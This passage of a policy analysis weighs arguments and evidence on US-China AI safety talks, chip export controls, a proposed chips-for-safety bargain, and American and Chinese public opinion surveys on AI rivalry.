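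*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, such as OpenAI, which warned that copyright rules would harm the United States in its race with China. But companies have commercial interests on both sides. According to Fudan University researchers, Anthropic published a paper in May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, on the importance of advanced chips to the American lead and on loopholes in the export controls. Tighter controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which wants to sell to them, gains from looser ones. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

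American rhetoric can't explain all of China's behaviour. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, China planned to replace American and allied chips two years before Trump first took office, with more than $100 billion in subsidies. This is strong evidence against the idea that the 2022 export controls created China's wish for self-sufficiency. It is weaker evidence against Rendall and his co-authors, because their concern is a race to superintelligence.

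Some of the signs they were looking for have begun to appear. China restricted the export of 23 AI technologies in October, the month their paper came out, and it had already undone Meta's purchase of Manus. But Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which a country in an all-out secret race would be unlikely to allow.

Beijing would have responded to the chip controls whatever Washington called them, so the effect of the word "race" is hard to isolate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also quotes a claim that the real race is mainly between American companies. If so, calmer language about China might do little to slow those companies down.

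### Cautious hope among Chinese analysts

Chinese scholars who write about the talks mostly favour them and blame American policy for the distrust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS argues that the idea of an "AI race" hides how connected the two countries' AI industries are and weakens incentives for safety. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warns that seeking safety through a technological lead may create a security dilemma. According to AI Safety in China, she says China would not accept a place in risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US".

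Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, has a more detailed plan that would extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and add practical rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the United States and China to agree on red lines for its use.

These scholars have to take the government's position into account. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) lists explaining China's policy positions abroad among CISS's aims. Xiao and colleagues repeated the foreign ministry's sentence on AI cooperation almost word for word when they introduced their June essays. Their general support for dialogue is therefore weak evidence of what they privately think. Admissions that official slogans leave out, such as Xiao's remark that a sweeping framework is unrealistic, are more informative. Concordia AI also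 chooses which experts to translate, and because it promotes safety work, it has a reason to choose those who take safety seriously.

A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions before the September talks: Washington should separate real security threats from technological competition, and it should show that any rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second condition. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and Anthropic took its newly released Fable 5 off the market for weeks. The order did restrain an American company, but its purpose was to keep the models from foreigners, so Beijing could reasonably see it as another attempt at containment.

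Few of these writers say what would change their minds. Sheehan does say the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade cooperation on safety for chips. The other entries in the table's last column are inferences from each group's arguments.

| Group | What it tends to discount | What should change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct first (McGuire, Moolenaar) | China's tests for extreme risks and its limits on buying H200s | China accepts a rule that slows one of its leading labs |
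| Narrow talks (Sheehan, Singer, Chan) | The two years without official talks | Chinese delegates again discuss only chips |
| Race talk (Rendall and colleagues) | Chinese industrial aims that predate the talk of a race | Evidence of a secret state programme to build superintelligence first |
| Chinese scholars (Xiao, Sun, Cai) | China's own export controls | Washington uses the talks mainly to demand limits on China's open models |

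### Whether to trade chips for safety

"Chips for safety" is a proposed bargain in which Washington would ease its chip controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. One argument for it is that the controls have failed. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations holds this view and wants a safety agreement like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached on nuclear weapons, according to The Wire China. If he is right about the controls, Washington would lose little by giving them up, but Beijing would also have little reason to promise stronger safety measures in exchange for their removal.

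Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that export controls hinder safety work, and warns that they also raise the risk of conflict. A bargain might suit Trump too, since his administration has already tied H20 chip sales to magnets. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) thought that an "AI deal" with China could define his legacy.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued for easing the controls without asking for anything in return. It relied on evidence that AI progress had levelled off, which the models of 2026 have contradicted.

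Singer opposes giving China chips in exchange for safety commitments, and thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Sheehan opposes the trade because keeping advanced AI safe takes sustained effort on problems that keep changing, and a government that made the effort only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. McGuire objects that China could use the chips to catch up and then break its promise.

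Sheehan's argument is strong, but it doesn't rule out every trade. China restricted fentanyl ingredients while seeking tariff relief, and this was useful because regulations can name specific chemicals, but nobody can list in advance everything a lab must do to control its next model. A trade would make more sense for something visible, such as a Chinese law requiring tests for extreme risks before a model is released. Even then, Beijing might delay a law it already wanted so that it could get something in return. Washington would also find it hard to take back the chips if China stopped enforcing the law.

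Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan need a stable American position to follow, and calls recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". If the Dutch government expects Washington to trade away its export controls, it has less reason to restrict Dutch companies.

Chinese analysts dislike the bargain for a different reason. Research assistants at Fudan University call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", but they don't think China will accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. If the controls are unjust, China shouldn't have to make concessions to have them removed. The researchers also say American testing of the H200 raises fears of tampering, which could explain some of Beijing's reluctance to buy the chip.

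Beijing's limits on H200 imports also make the bargain harder to arrange. China might offer more for Nvidia's best chips or advanced chipmaking machines, but Washington least wants to sell those.

Another possibility, which Triolo suggested to DigiChina, is to let China use powerful American models to defend its critical infrastructure. This would address a fear that Mythos created, without supplying chips for training. But attackers could use the same models, and Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

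### Testing four common inferences

Many Chinese commentators infer hostile intent from the chip controls, but either fear or ambition could explain them, and some changes to the controls may reflect trade deals or disputes between departments. If chip deliveries measure sincerity, as they do in the Fudan test, Beijing also has to explain why it kept out so many chips that Washington had approved.

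Willingness to talk is weak evidence of sincerity. McGuire says China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, and McGuire thinks the motive is the access to technology that a dialogue might bring. If so, Beijing's agreement in May revealed little. A change in what a government asks for is more informative, so Beijing's reported request for technical discussions in 2026 is better evidence of real interest than its decision to attend. That evidence is still modest, because technical discussions are also a good way for China to learn what American labs know.

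McGuire and Bessent think an American lead makes China readier to negotiate. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". But the lead shrank during 2026 while the talks advanced. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily, the best Chinese models were about 15% behind on benchmark scores early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after a September release. Beijing agreed to talks in May and to the incident channel in September. The alarm over Mythos explains this progress better than the size of the lead does.

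McGuire's own historical example also suggests that alarm leads to agreements. He notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the years when talks were failing. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. The Cold War is therefore poor evidence that a lead helps produce agreements, though a lead may still help with one on AI. McGuire is right that nobody should wait for a disaster, but a frightening, harmless demonstration might have some of the same effect.

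A vague readout doesn't prove that talks have failed. The Geneva readouts contained almost no commitments, but the nuclear statement followed six months later. It isn't clear how much Geneva contributed to it. Events after a meeting are usually a better guide to its success than the wording of its summary, so the lack of any public follow-up by officials in November is a worse sign for the new dialogue than the brevity of the September texts.

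### What the public thinks

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% to 34%). Only 12% of respondents thought the United States was ahead of China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead and a third were unsure. Most of those with an opinion therefore disagree with Bessent about which country is ahead.

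In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered U.S. voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might mean losing the lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A year earlier, a majority in another of the company's polls supported slowing China's AI development. Voters can hold both views, but the 2026 question assumed that stricter regulation might cause the country to lose its lead. Sheehan disputes that assumption, pointing out that China has the world's most detailed AI regulations and that they did not dramatically slow innovation there.

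A March 2026 poll found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants copyright protection from AI, commissioned the poll. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests the public is more competitive than that poll implies, and found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership.

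The most relevant survey of Chinese opinion is by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which collected 2,000 valid online responses from adults in mainland China in July and September 2025. Respondents could agree with more than one statement about American strategy. About 79% agreed that the United States was "attempting to contain China's development and rise", 13% that it wanted healthy competition, and 15% that it wanted to cooperate for shared prosperity.

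The survey also asked people to rate threats to China from 1 to 5. Competition with the United States scored highest at 3.60, while a technology blockade scored 3.28 and uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI scored 2.86. Some respondents may have given the answers they thought safe, but the order resembles the priorities Chinese officials reportedly showed in Geneva. The survey took place before Mythos, so concern about AI may have grown since.

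Chinese people can distrust the United States and still support cooperating with it. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues found in spring 2025 that 83% of respondents did not see the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment. The researchers did not ask about AI.

An experiment in the Tsinghua survey bears on the argument about race talk. Some respondents read news reports about trade with the United States before answering, and others read nothing. Those who read nothing rated the United States at 41 out of 100 on average. The average was 35 among those who read negative reports, 48 for positive reports and 50 for neutral ones. News reports can evidently change people's view of a rival, at least for a few minutes. It is much less certain that they change the minds of officials,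 who have their own sources of information.

Nobody appears to have asked AI experts in both countries the same questions about rivalry and cooperation. Claims about what "Chinese experts" or "American experts" believe therefore rest mostly on the views of those who choose to publish. Many of them have worked for a government or take part in the talks they are judging.
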